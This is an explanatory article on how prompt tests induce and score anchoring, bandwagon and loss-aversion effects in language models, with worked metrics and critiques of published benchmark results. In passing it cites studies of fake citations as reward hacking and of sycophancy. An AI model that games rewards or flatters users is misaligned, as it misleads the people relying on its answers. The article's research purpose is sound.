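# Anchoring, bandwagon and loss-aversion effects in language models: how prompts induce and measure them

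## The three effects in people and the parts of a prompt test

Psychologists documented anchoring, the bandwagon effect and loss aversion in human judgement over the second half of the twentieth century. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number presented earlier. The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt an answer because most other people have, and loss aversion is the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Researchers now look for these effects in large language models, the programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT use to produce text in reply to a written prompt.

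There is reason to expect these effects in language models because the models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then tune them with human instructions and ratings. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave this reason for testing 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. "Bias" here describes only a model's answers. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), which presents a toolkit for setting how strongly simulated people show a bias, defines bias as a measurable pattern in responses. The paper adds that a model can match the human pattern without anything inside it resembling the human bias.

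### The human experiments

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune. Each participant watched the wheel stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

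The anchoring index puts such a result on a scale that works for any quantity. It divides the gap between the two estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means people repeated them. In the wheel experiment, the estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did.

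Those two medians don't show whether the low or the high number had more effect, because we don't know what people would have estimated without the wheel. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) added a calibration group, whose members estimated each quantity without an anchor. The experimenters then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. This makes a "low" anchor about equally low for every question, so results can be pooled across questions. For the length of the Mississippi, the calibration median was 800 miles. People who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median of 300, and people who considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The index is the difference between those two medians divided by the difference between the anchors, 1,200 / 1,930, or about 0.62. The calibration median also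 lets us measure each anchor's effect separately. The low anchor moved the median 68% of the way from 800 to 70, and the high anchor moved it 58% of the way from 800 to 2,000.

How far an anchor moves people's estimates depends on the question. The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with about 5,000 participants, included four anchoring questions. The mean answers give an anchoring index of about 0.47 for the number of babies born in the United States each day and about 0.25 for the distance from San Francisco to New York, which most people have at least some idea of.

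The classic experiment on the bandwagon effect comes from Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Asch put one male student into a group of seven to nine and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others all worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they gave the same wrong answer. The student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all their answers before giving his own. The 123 students tested this way erred on 36.8% of those 12 comparisons, while a control group of 37 students, who wrote down their judgements without knowing anyone else's, erred on 0.7%. The difference of roughly 36 percentage points is the conformity shift, which is the change in how often people pick an answer once others have picked it.

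Errors varied widely around that average. Twenty-nine of the 123 participants never erred, and six erred on all twelve comparisons. The error rate also ranged from 17.1% on one comparison to 54.5% on another. The 0.7% error rate shows that the lines were easy to judge and that hardly any of the errors came from the task itself.

Loss aversion shows up in gambles that people turn down. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students how large a prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202, although any prize above $100 makes the bet profitable on average. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, cite an experiment in which only 45% of people would play a gamble with equal chances of winning $2,000 and losing $500, which gains the player $750 on average. However,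 78% took the same gamble when the alternative was worded as "$0 with certainty".

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is how many times as much a loss weighs in a choice as a gain of equal size, so λ = 1 means equal weight. Tversky and Kahneman's students had a median λ of 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates, with a mean of 1.955.

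### From the laboratory to the prompt

A prompt test follows the same logic as these experiments, with a model in place of the participant. The experimenter gives the model a task, such as a question or a choice, and adds a cue, meaning words that pull the answer in one direction. The cue can be a number, a reported majority, or a threatened or possible loss. The same task without the cue is the clean prompt, which serves the same purpose as Asch's control group.

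A person who has already estimated the length of the Mississippi cannot set that estimate aside when asked again, so the psychologists needed separate groups of students. A model can answer both versions of a question without having seen the other, as long as the experimenter sends them in separate calls. Malberg and colleagues do this. In their anchoring test, a manager has to allocate part of a budget, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The cued version adds a single sentence, such as a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

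The prompts below are invented, one for each effect. The last column contains a neutral cue, a passage of similar length and form that does not push the answer in any direction. The cue goes before the clean prompt.

| Effect | Clean prompt | Cued prompt | Neutral cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | "How long is the Danube in kilometres? Reply with one number." | "Is the Danube longer or shorter than 900 kilometres? How long is the Danube in kilometres? Reply with one number." (A second version has 6,000 in place of 900.) | "Does the Danube flow into the Black Sea?" |
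| Bandwagon | "Does sound travel faster in water than in air? Answer yes or no." | "In a recent quiz, 85% of people answered no to this question. Does sound travel faster in water than in air? Answer yes or no." | "In a recent quiz, people of all ages answered this question." |
| Loss aversion | "Choose A or B. A: you receive $50. B: a fair coin decides whether you receive $110 or $10." | "You have just received $50. Choose A or B. A: you keep it. B: a fair coin decides whether you win $60 more or lose $40 of it." | "You have just sat down at a table." |

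The gamble is harder to design than the other two because removing the possible loss would change the bet itself. The two versions must therefore leave the player with the same amounts of money, here $50 for A and either $110 or $10 for B, and differ only in whether they describe the $10 as a loss of $40.

Prompt tests include a neutral cue because a cued prompt contains more text than a clean one, and the extra text can move answers by itself. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a test of judge models, which are language models that score or compare answers. The experimenters showed them pairs of texts from the same source with irrelevant labels attached. A judge that ignored the labels would score about 0 on a measure of movement towards the side the label favoured. With an ordinary prompt, Gemma and Zephyr scored 0.42 and Mistral 0.49, while Qwen2.5-7B moved towards calling a tie.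 An experimenter who compared only a meaningful label with no label would attribute all of such a shift to the label's meaning.

Recent studies compare the cue with neutral text of the same length. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, the cue is one sentence at the end of a product description. In one comparison, one product has the cue and its rival has a neutral sentence of the same length. In another, both products have neutral sentences, and neither should win. If one does, something other than the cue is affecting the choice. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a placebo for a note that attributes a wrong answer to a source. The placebo is a plain factual restatement, padded to the same length as the note and placed in the same position.

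Neutral wording is hard to write. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses two reference prompts for a request to cite sources. One is the question alone. The other adds "Be specific and detailed" to control for length, because a longer answer has more room for citations even if nobody asked for them. That suits the experiment, but the same instruction would be a poor neutral cue for a yes/no question. Irrelevant text isn't necessarily neutral either. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) includes among its cues a "fun fact" about one of the wrong options, which the prompt itself presents as possibly irrelevant. It counts as a cue because drawing attention to an option may be enough to lead the model to choose it. A neutral passage should therefore mention all of the options or none of them.

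Models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and comparing how often each answer appears. In a pilot experiment on how wording affects a choice between two disease programmes, Liu and colleagues asked each of 15 scenarios 10 times, giving 150 answers per condition, even though they used a low temperature of 0.25. For open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, their toolkit reads the probability of each option directly instead of sampling.

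Malberg and colleagues instead set the temperature to 0, where the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and used 1,000 different tests for each bias. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average over many scenarios. It is less informative about any single scenario, because a model that leans 51 to 49 towards an answer looks the same as one that is certain of it.

The order of the options needs the same attention. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that its shopping agents picked the first product too often. If the option that "most people prefer" always comes first, a preference for the first option will look like a bandwagon effect. Shuffling the order removes this bias on average, and Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests.

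Pointing the cue in both directions also helps. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had a model compare two answers after telling it that 80% of people believed one was better, then repeated the comparison with the 80% favoring the other. Their score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the majority's answer both times. Choosing at random would give a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The older model GPT-3.5 scored 0.524, and 0.25 is a fairer baseline for that result than 0. Every score of this kind should be reported with its chance level.

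### Three kinds of task, three kinds of score

What to measure depends on the sort of answer the task allows.

In a known-answer task the experimenter holds the correct answer, as with the question about sound in water. Two scores apply. The accuracy change is the share of correct answers with the cue minus the share without it. The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes to the cued option when the cue appears. They can come apart. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right on the clean prompt and 70 right when the cue always names the wrong answer. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points. Perhaps 10 answers flipped to the cued option and nothing else moved, for a flip rate of 10%. Or perhaps 18 flipped and 8 moved the other way, from wrong to right, for a flip rate of 18%. The cue can hardly have attracted those 8, so they are a warning that some of the 18 may be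 noise as well. (Some experimenters would divide by the 80 items that had room to flip, which gives 12.5% and 22.5%. It is worth checking which denominator a paper uses.)

A second weakness of accuracy is that it falls when the cue names a wrong answer and rises when the cue names the right one, so a model that always follows the stated majority will score high on a test whose majorities are usually correct. The flip rate counts changed answers in both cases.

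The answer to an estimation task is a number. It may have a true value, as the length of the Danube does, but scoring it as right or wrong is too coarse, because a shift from 2,800 km to 2,790 km would count as a change just as a shift to 900 km would. The anchoring index uses the size of the shift. It requires answers to both a low and a high anchor, and ideally an estimate made without an anchor, falling between the two.

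A preference task, such as accepting or declining a gamble, has no correct answer, so the experimenter cannot measure a drop in accuracy. Instead, the experimenter varies the possible gains and losses until the model's choice changes, and uses that point to calculate λ, which measures how heavily the model weighs losses against gains.

Malberg and colleagues measured all three effects on one scale, which runs from −1 to 1. In its most common form, the score is the difference between the clean and the cued answer divided by the larger of the two. Averaged over their 20 models, it was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for both the bandwagon effect and loss aversion. The scale is useful for ranking models, but the 0.39 is not an anchoring index, and the 0.33 for loss aversion does not convert into a λ. Comparing the 0.39 with the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune therefore does not show that the models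 of 2024 anchored about as much as people.

A model may score low on bias because it often fails to do the task. The smallest version of Llama was, on average, one of the least biased models in that experiment, but it also failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests.

### Two questions to carry forward

It is easy to confuse an error caused by a cue with one caused by the difficulty of the task. In another demonstration from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The order of the numbers accounts for the gap of 1,738 between the groups, but even the better group was off by more than 38,000. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both gaps to people starting from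 a first partial result and adjusting too little. Comparing the groups establishes only that the order of the numbers affected the estimates, not why both groups were so far from the correct answer.

Difficult questions can also produce flips without a cue. Suppose a model answers each of 100 hard questions correctly 70% of the time. An experimenter runs the clean prompt once, keeps the 70 questions the model got right, and asks those again with a cue. Even if the cue does nothing, the model will get only about 49 right the second time, and the experimenter will report that the cue made 30% of the correct answers wrong. With questions that the model gets right 99% of the time, the same procedure yields 1%. This is regression toward the mean, which the 1974 article illustrates with flight instructors. They noticed that trainees they praised for a very smooth landing usually landed worse the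 next time, and concluded that praise does harm. The experimenter can detect the mistake by running the clean prompt a second time or by running the neutral cue.

Following a cue can be reasonable. The wheel of fortune was a strong design because participants saw the number come up by chance, so they should have given it no weight. Most cues are less clear. Someone who asks whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles presumably picked that number for a reason, and the river is about 2,300 miles long. People who saw this high anchor gave a median estimate of 1,500 miles, much closer to the truth than the 800 from people who saw no anchor. Their answers score high on anchoring but are also more accurate. A sensible reasoner should give an informative cue like this some weight.

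Experiments on prices suggest that the apparent source of a number may matter to people, though the evidence is patchy. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2003 that the last two digits of students' social security numbers predicted what they would pay for wine and other goods. Two later experiments drew the numbers by rolling dice and found no effect. The dice may have made it obvious that the numbers were meaningless, but the later experiments also differed in other ways, such as having participants price goods to sell.

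The same doubt applies to reported majorities, because other people's answers are often evidence. Asch could treat agreement with the group as error only because his subjects could see the lines for themselves. A language model told that 85% of people answered no can check that answer only against what it learned in training, so how much weight the 85% deserves depends on how reliable that knowledge is.

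## Misleading sentences added to finance, medical and legal questions

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, tested whether models defer to a reported majority even when they already know the answer. They took professional questions with two options and a known answer, added a sentence or two favouring the wrong option, and counted how many the models still answered correctly.

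The finance questions are sentences from meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates. The model has to decide whether each sentence is "hawkish" (leaning towards tighter monetary policy) or "dovish" (leaning towards looser policy). The medical questions are yes-or-no research questions from PubMedQA, a collection drawn from the abstracts of biomedical papers. Lyu and colleagues dropped the ones whose answer was "maybe". The legal questions cover citizenship and the granting of licences, and come from LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks.

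In these examples, A is the correct option and B is the wrong one. The bandwagon cue is the sentence "Most people think the correct answer is Option B." The loss-aversion cue is a statement that choosing B will bring no punishment if B is wrong, while choosing A will bring severe punishment if A is wrong. Because A is always correct, the punishment would never apply, but a model can only know this if it knows the answer. The third cue is a statement that B is the answer to 70% of all the questions and A to 30%. Lyu and colleagues classify this cue as availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A final condition includes all three cues in the prompt.

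Each model answered 500 questions per condition at temperature 0, except gpt-4o, which answered 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Clean prompt | 70/30 frequencies | Majority | Punishment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | gpt-3.5-turbo | 97.0 | 69.2 | 46.8 | 79.8 | 1.6 |
| Finance | gpt-4o | 98.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 52.0 | 19.0 |
| Finance | Llama 70B | 100.0 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 90.5 | 73.8 |
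| Medicine | gpt-3.5-turbo | 93.4 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 61.4 | 1.4 |
| Medicine | gpt-4o | 94.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Medicine | Llama 70B | 97.4 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 5.8 |
| Law | gpt-3.5-turbo | 94.2 | 79.6 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 21.8 |
| Law | gpt-4o | 98.0 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Law | Llama 70B | 94.2 | 59.2 | 7.8 | 86.4 | 2.0 |

These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. OpenAI released gpt-4o in May 2024 and has replaced it several times since. Other models gave biased answers too. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. It used its own 220 decision scenarios, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

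### Separating the cue from the difficulty

The 46.8% that gpt-3.5-turbo scored on finance under the majority cue isn't enough on its own to show that the cue misled it. Tossing a coin for each of the 500 questions would give 234 or fewer correct answers about one time in twelve, so perhaps the model just found the questions too hard. The cue's effect is clearer in medicine, where gpt-4o scored 4% under the punishment cue. The chance of getting four or fewer right out of 100 by tossing a coin is about 3 in 10<sup>24</sup>, so something must have steered the model to the wrong options, most likely the cue.

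In the clean-prompt column, gpt-3.5-turbo got 97.0% of the finance questions right, so the majority cue lowered its accuracy by about 50 points, and question difficulty explains very little of its low score. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, used this drop from the clean prompt as their score. They added a biased sentence to the end of two-option questions, and accuracy fell for all four of their models.

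The April 2025 version of the paper by Lyu and colleagues includes the clean-prompt column needed for the subtraction. A later version adds a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, but omits that column. In November 2025 the paper got a new title, *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making*, and its abstract now summarises the results as average "bias scores" instead of accuracies.

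The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 54.6% on finance under the majority cue, which is close to guessing. Its clean accuracy is unknown, so the questions may have been hard for it even without the cue. Lyu and colleagues also tested a method that allows an indirect estimate, in which the model rewrites the prompt before answering and mostly deletes the cue. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.2% with rewritten prompts. For the other three models, whose clean accuracy is known, accuracy after rewriting was 2 to 23 points lower than on the clean prompt in all 36 combinations of model, subject and cue. The clean accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on finance is therefore probably above 84%, and the cue probably lowered its score by about 30 points or more.

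The drop in correct answers gives a lower limit on the flip rate. Each question has only two options and the cue always favours the wrong one, so every answer that changes from right to wrong is a flip to the cued option. gpt-4o's correct medical answers fell from 94 to 4, so at least 90 answers flipped.

The experiment has no neutral cue, so the extra text might have lowered scores somewhat whatever it said. That can't have contributed much in the most extreme cases. On the legal questions, Llama 70B's score fell from 94.2% to 86.4% with the punishment cue and to 7.8% with the majority cue, which is much shorter. The content of the sentence must matter far more than its length. Its position in the prompt may matter too. In the example that Lyu and colleagues print with all three cues, the majority sentence comes after the text to classify, and the other two come before it.

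Small differences in the table mean little, because with 100 questions the 63% for gpt-4o has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Some figures are also odd. Llama's 90.5% on finance would mean 452.5 correct answers out of 500, and the same Llama results appear under the name Llama 3 in the first version of the paper and Llama 3.1 in the later one. A perfect score on 500 hand-labelled sentences is also surprising, because human annotators usually get a few wrong. None of these problems could produce a drop of 50 points or more.

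### When a majority is evidence

A short calculation shows when a model should give way to a reported majority.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability p before it reads the cue, and suppose that majorities pick the correct option on questions like this one with frequency r. Once the model reads that most people prefer B, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of A against B:

odds of A = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

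These odds fall below 1 only if r is larger than p. A model that assigns 94% probability to its answer should therefore switch only if it estimates that majorities are right more than 94% of the time. "Most people" are unlikely to be that reliable about the findings of a biomedical paper or the wording of a licence. On questions that the models usually get right, most of the switching seems to be a mistake.

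However, this depends on the question. One of the tasks Sun and Kok used asks how a typical person would judge the cause of something in a short story. They did not test a majority cue on this task. Such a test would have made little sense, because a true report of what most people think would be the answer.

The same reasoning applies to the 70/30 cue, which is ordinary statistical evidence if the model has no reason to doubt it. The cue justifies a switch only where the model is less than 70% sure of A. On medicine, gpt-3.5-turbo was wrong 6.6% of the time without a cue. If its confidence matched its accuracy, at most 22% of the questions (0.066 / 0.30) could have had a 30% or greater chance of error. But its accuracy fell by 73 points, far more than trusting the frequencies would explain unless its confidence was much lower than its accuracy.

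The majority cue lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by 14 points on finance and 86 on law. Confidence doesn't explain the difference, since the model's accuracy without the cue was above 94% on both. The drop on law may be larger because the 500 legal questions cover only two subjects. Questions on the same subject are presumably alike in form, so a single quirk in how the model handles that form could affect hundreds of answers.

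### The punishment cue changes the payoffs

More fundamentally, the punishment cue may not test loss aversion, because an agent without loss aversion might respond to it the same way.

To see this, give the model 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for wrongly choosing B, and a penalty of c points for wrongly choosing A. If A is correct with probability p, the expected scores are:

choosing A: p − (1 − p)c

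choosing B: 1 − p

A has the higher expected score only if

p > (1 + c) / (2 + c)

An agent that weights losses and gains equally has a threshold of 0.5 when there is no penalty, so it picks the more likely option. The threshold rises to 0.67 with c = 1, 0.92 with c = 10, and 0.99 with c = 100. If the agent is 90% sure of A and the penalty is 10, it expects 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 points from A and 0.1 points from B. It therefore chooses B, even though it believes A is nine times as likely to be correct.

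A penalty c above about 14.7 could explain what gpt-4o did on the medical questions. Its clean accuracy was 94%, and if it were 94% sure of every answer, B would be the better choice above that penalty. The cue includes the word "severe" but no number for the punishment, and a severe punishment could easily outweigh 15 correct answers.

Loss aversion would raise the threshold further, because a loss-averse agent treats a penalty of c as if it were λc. Only the product λc enters the formula, so an agent with λ = 2.25 and a penalty of 10 makes the same choices as an agent with λ = 1 and a penalty of 22.5. Nobody can infer λ from these answers while the size of the penalty is unstated, which is why experimenters usually estimate it from gambles with stated amounts.

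The calculation also predicts more switching where a model is less sure, and the table partly fits this. All three models lost the most accuracy to the punishment cue on medicine, which was also the subject where gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o had their lowest clean accuracy. Llama 70B had its lowest clean accuracy on law. A proper check would compare individual questions, because an agent that weighs the penalty should give up its least confident answers first.

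There is still a good case for counting the 90 lost answers as errors, whatever produced them, because the task is to give the correct label. The finance prompt begins with a request to help classify an economic phenomenon and contains no instruction to collect points or avoid punishment. Someone who needs to know whether a treatment works is badly served by an answer chosen because it was the safer one to get wrong.

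The reply is right about the errors, but it doesn't show that loss aversion caused them. A model may have sensibly answered a different question from the user's, about which answer carries less risk. A better control would threaten the same severe penalty for a wrong answer of either kind. The threshold would then return to 0.5, and the more likely option would be the better choice for any agent, loss-averse or not. Asking the model for the probability that A is correct would also help, since a penalty for choosing A gives no reason to think A less likely.

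Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the prompt: "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias." On the medical questions, the warning raised gpt-4o's accuracy from 63% to 90% under the majority cue, but only from 4% to 14% under the punishment cue. Accuracy under the punishment cue rose only from 52% to 53% on finance, but from 54% to 70% on law. We would expect the small gains in medicine and finance if the model was weighing the stakes, because a warning about bias doesn't change the stakes. They could also occur because the punishment cue is harder to counteract.

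Asking the model to reason step by step gave even less consistent results. With the punishment cue on medical questions, the figure for gpt-4o rose from 4% to 46%, but the figure for Llama 70B fell from 66.4% to 3.0%. Extra reasoning could lead a model to disregard the threat as irrelevant to the medical question, or to choose B as the safer option.

Warnings may also fail because, to ignore a sentence, a model has to work out what it would have answered without it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) reported that models, like people, are poor at this. The paper studied facts such as a job applicant's race or gender, but the difficulty should be similar for a reported majority.

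### Rewriting the prompt

If a model can't ignore a cue, another option is to remove the cue before the model answers. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed having the model remove the cue itself, a method they call self-help. The model first gets the whole prompt with an instruction to rewrite it "such that a reviewer would not be biased by cognitive bias", then answers the rewritten version.

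A test of prompt rewriting used invented college applications. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of applicants when asked whether to admit them and 78.0% when asked whether to reject them. After it rewrote the prompts, the rates were 27.0% and 28.0%, so the gap almost disappeared, but both rates also fell. Llama 2 13B's rates rose instead, from 0.2% and 6.2% to 35.5% and 31.1%. Rewriting evidently did more than remove the bias. We can't tell from the experiment whether the new decisions were better, because nobody knows how many of the invented students deserved a place.

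Echterhoff and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten prompts still contained the biasing words. GPT-4 left them in 2.7% of the prompts that varied the admit/reject wording and in none of the prompts that mentioned an applicant's gender. The researchers conclude that more capable models are better at rewriting, but the pattern is uneven. GPT-3.5 left the words in 17.2% of the admit/reject prompts, while the smaller Llama 2 13B removed them from all. When the possible bias came from the model's own earlier decisions, the cue couldn't be deleted, so the experimenters could only ask the model to review those decisions. The two Llama models then changed 40% to 52% of their decisions, which looks more like they were inconsistent than that they were correcting a bias.

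Lyu and colleagues add two steps before the rewriting. The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether any of them contains a bias. If none does, it answers the prompt unchanged. If one does, it names the type of bias, rewrites the prompt, and checks the result again. Repeating the check matters when a prompt contains several cues. In one of their examples, self-help turned the threat into an assurance that the model could answer "without fear of punishment" but kept the sentence about what most people believe, and the answer was still wrong. The longer method removed all three cues. On medical questions with all three cues, gpt-4o scored 0% without rewriting, 77% with self-help and 88% with the longer method.

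Because these questions have known answers, they can also be used to measure how much rewriting lowers accuracy when a prompt contains no misleading cue. On clean finance questions, self-help lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 97.0% to 81.8%, and the longer method lowered it to 83.0%. The 83.0% is almost the same as the 84.0% to 86.2% that the model scored after rewriting finance prompts that contained cues. The rewriting seems to have removed nearly all of the cues' effect and to have caused the remaining loss itself.

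In one printed example, the original prompt asked the model to classify a sentence about trade deficits. Self-help rewrote it as an open question about how trade deficits might affect prices and exchange rates, omitting the classification task, and the model then chose the wrong label. This may also explain why self-help gave gpt-4o 90% on medical prompts with a single cue but only 69% on clean ones. The model can delete an obviously suspect sentence and leave the question alone, but when there is no such sentence, it may follow the instruction to remove bias by changing the question itself.

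Checking for bias first is meant to prevent this, and it mostly did for gpt-4o, whose accuracy on clean medical questions was 91% with the longer method and 94% with no rewriting. A weaker model may not be able to make that check. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, a study of social stereotypes, found that Llama2-7B-Chat labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. At that error rate, almost every clean prompt would be rewritten.

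The experiment also overstates the benefit of rewriting, and better detection would not fix this. Every cue favours the wrong answer, so deleting it can only help. Outside the experiment, a doctor might tell a model that most of the radiologists who saw a scan thought the lump was harmless, or that missing a cancer would be much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. These sentences closely resemble the majority and punishment cues, but the doctor would want the model to take both into account. A fairer test would use cues that favour the correct answer half of the time. Deleting those cues would lower accuracy on questions the model could not answer correctly without them.

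## Paired scenarios that differ only in the biasing passage

Lyu and colleagues could count wrong answers because their questions had an answer key. Malberg and colleagues asked questions with no correct answer, such as what share of a budget a marketing manager should spend on social media, so they measured how much a model's answer changes when one passage of the prompt changes. Their benchmark, which first appeared in 2024 and was published in 2025, has 1,000 pairs of prompts for each of 30 biases.

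Pairing scenarios helps control for difficulty, because both versions describe the same situation and should be about equally hard. A consistent difference between the answers then has to come from whatever the experimenter changed. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) defines prompt-induced bias as a change in a decision "caused solely by biased wording". Whether a pair isolates the wording depends on what the two versions contain, which differs considerably between the tests for anchoring, the bandwagon effect and loss aversion.

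### Building the pairs

Malberg and colleagues wrote a control template and a treatment template for each bias, with gaps for the details. GPT-4o wrote 200 management scenarios, one for each of eight manager positions in 25 industries, and filled the gaps to fit each scenario. Where both templates had the same gap, the program copied the control version's text into the treatment version. Each scenario produced five pairs per bias. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three.

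The anchoring pair is the simplest. It presents the budget decision described earlier with and without a question such as the one about 87%, so the control version is a true clean prompt. The instructions for filling the gaps forbid any numbers in the description, which leaves the anchor as the only figure in the prompt. A manager who hears 87% might reasonably infer that allocations of about that size are under discussion. The control has no neutral question, such as whether the manager has discussed the budget with colleagues, so the score includes any effect of being asked something first. Each pair also has only one anchor, so an anchoring index can't be calculated.

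Both prompts in the bandwagon pair mention a majority opinion, so neither is a clean prompt. In an example adapted to medicine, a cardiologist has to choose between continued medication (opinion A) and immediate surgery (opinion B). The prompt calls the two opinions "equally reasonable" and adds that colleagues usually express opinion A and that this opinion is getting stronger. The other version swaps the labels but keeps the sentence about colleagues, so the majority now backs surgery. A model that judges the case on its merits will choose the same treatment both times, while a model that follows the majority will choose A both times.

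Swapping the labels cancels out a model's preference for surgery or for medication, but not a preference for the letter A, which would look just like following the majority. That preference should average out over many pairs if the majority holds opinion B as often as opinion A.

A more basic problem is that following the majority may be the right answer here. By the calculation for the finance and medical questions, a model should switch when it estimates that majorities are right more often than its own first answer. If the two opinions are equally reasonable, the model's first answer has a 50% chance of being right, so it should follow any majority that is right more than half the time. The cardiologist therefore has no good reason to ignore the majority, unlike Lyu and colleagues' models, whose first answers were mostly right.

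The two versions of the loss-aversion scenario also differ only in which option comes first. One option is a sure gain, say $100. The other is a coin toss that either wins a multiple of that amount, g × $100, or loses $100. Malberg and colleagues count consistently choosing the sure gain as loss aversion, reasoning that the coin toss pays more on average. Their condition that g is above 2 isn't enough to ensure this. The coin toss pays (g − 1) × $50 on average, which exceeds $100 only if g is above 3. At g = 2.5 it pays $75, so the sure $100 is the better choice.

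An agent that weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains values the coin toss at (g − λ) × $50, so it accepts the toss when g is above 2 + λ. This threshold is 3 for an agent without loss aversion (λ = 1) and 4.25 for one with the λ of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found in their students. The two agents would therefore choose differently only when g is between 3 and 4.25. Even in that range, a model averse to risk in general would also take the sure amount, and the pair has no version without a possible loss to distinguish risk aversion from loss aversion.

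### How the score works

Malberg and colleagues use one formula for every pair:

m = k × (|a1 − y1| − |a2 − y2|) / max(|a1 − y1|, |a2 − y2|)

Here a1 is the answer to the control version and a2 the answer to the treatment version. The reference values y1 and y2 are points on the answer scale, one for each version, and |a1 − y1| is the distance between the control answer and its reference. Dividing by the larger of the two distances keeps m between −1 and 1. The experimenters set the factor k to 1 or −1 so that a positive m means movement in the direction the bias predicts.

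Suppose the reference is 80 in both versions, k is 1, and the model answers 40 to the control version and 60 to the treatment version. The distances are 40 and 20, so m = (40 − 20) / 40 = 0.5, meaning the answer moved half the distance to the reference. If the answer moves towards the reference without passing it, m is the same quantity as the 68% and 58% calculated from Jacowitz and Kahneman's data for the two Mississippi anchors.

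The two references can differ, which is useful when the options swap positions. In the bandwagon test, for example, answers run from 1 (very likely opinion A) to 7 (very likely opinion B). If the majority holds opinion A, with y1 = 7 and y2 = 1, a model that answers 1 both times would score 1, one that answers 7 both times would score −1, and one that answers 1 and then 7 would score 0.

The trouble is that the formula measures a shift relative to the distance available and ignores its actual size. These are some possible answers on the percentage scale, with a reference of 80 and k = 1:

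| Control answer | Treatment answer | Distances from 80 | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 and 20 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 80 | 10 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 and 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 100 | 20 and 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 and 10 | −1 |

Moving from 70 to 80, the smallest step the scale allows, earns the maximum score, as does moving from 0 to 80. Moving from 60 to 100 scores 0 because the answer ends up as far above the reference as it started below it. When a model's answers lie near the reference, a single step can score 1 or −1, depending on its direction. Reporting the average shift in percentage points next to m would let readers tell small shifts from large ones.

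### What the 20 models scored

Individual models often scored far from the averages of 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for the other two biases. The table gives Malberg and colleagues' results for ten of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, and for a baseline that chooses options at random.

| Model | Anchoring | Bandwagon | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
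| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
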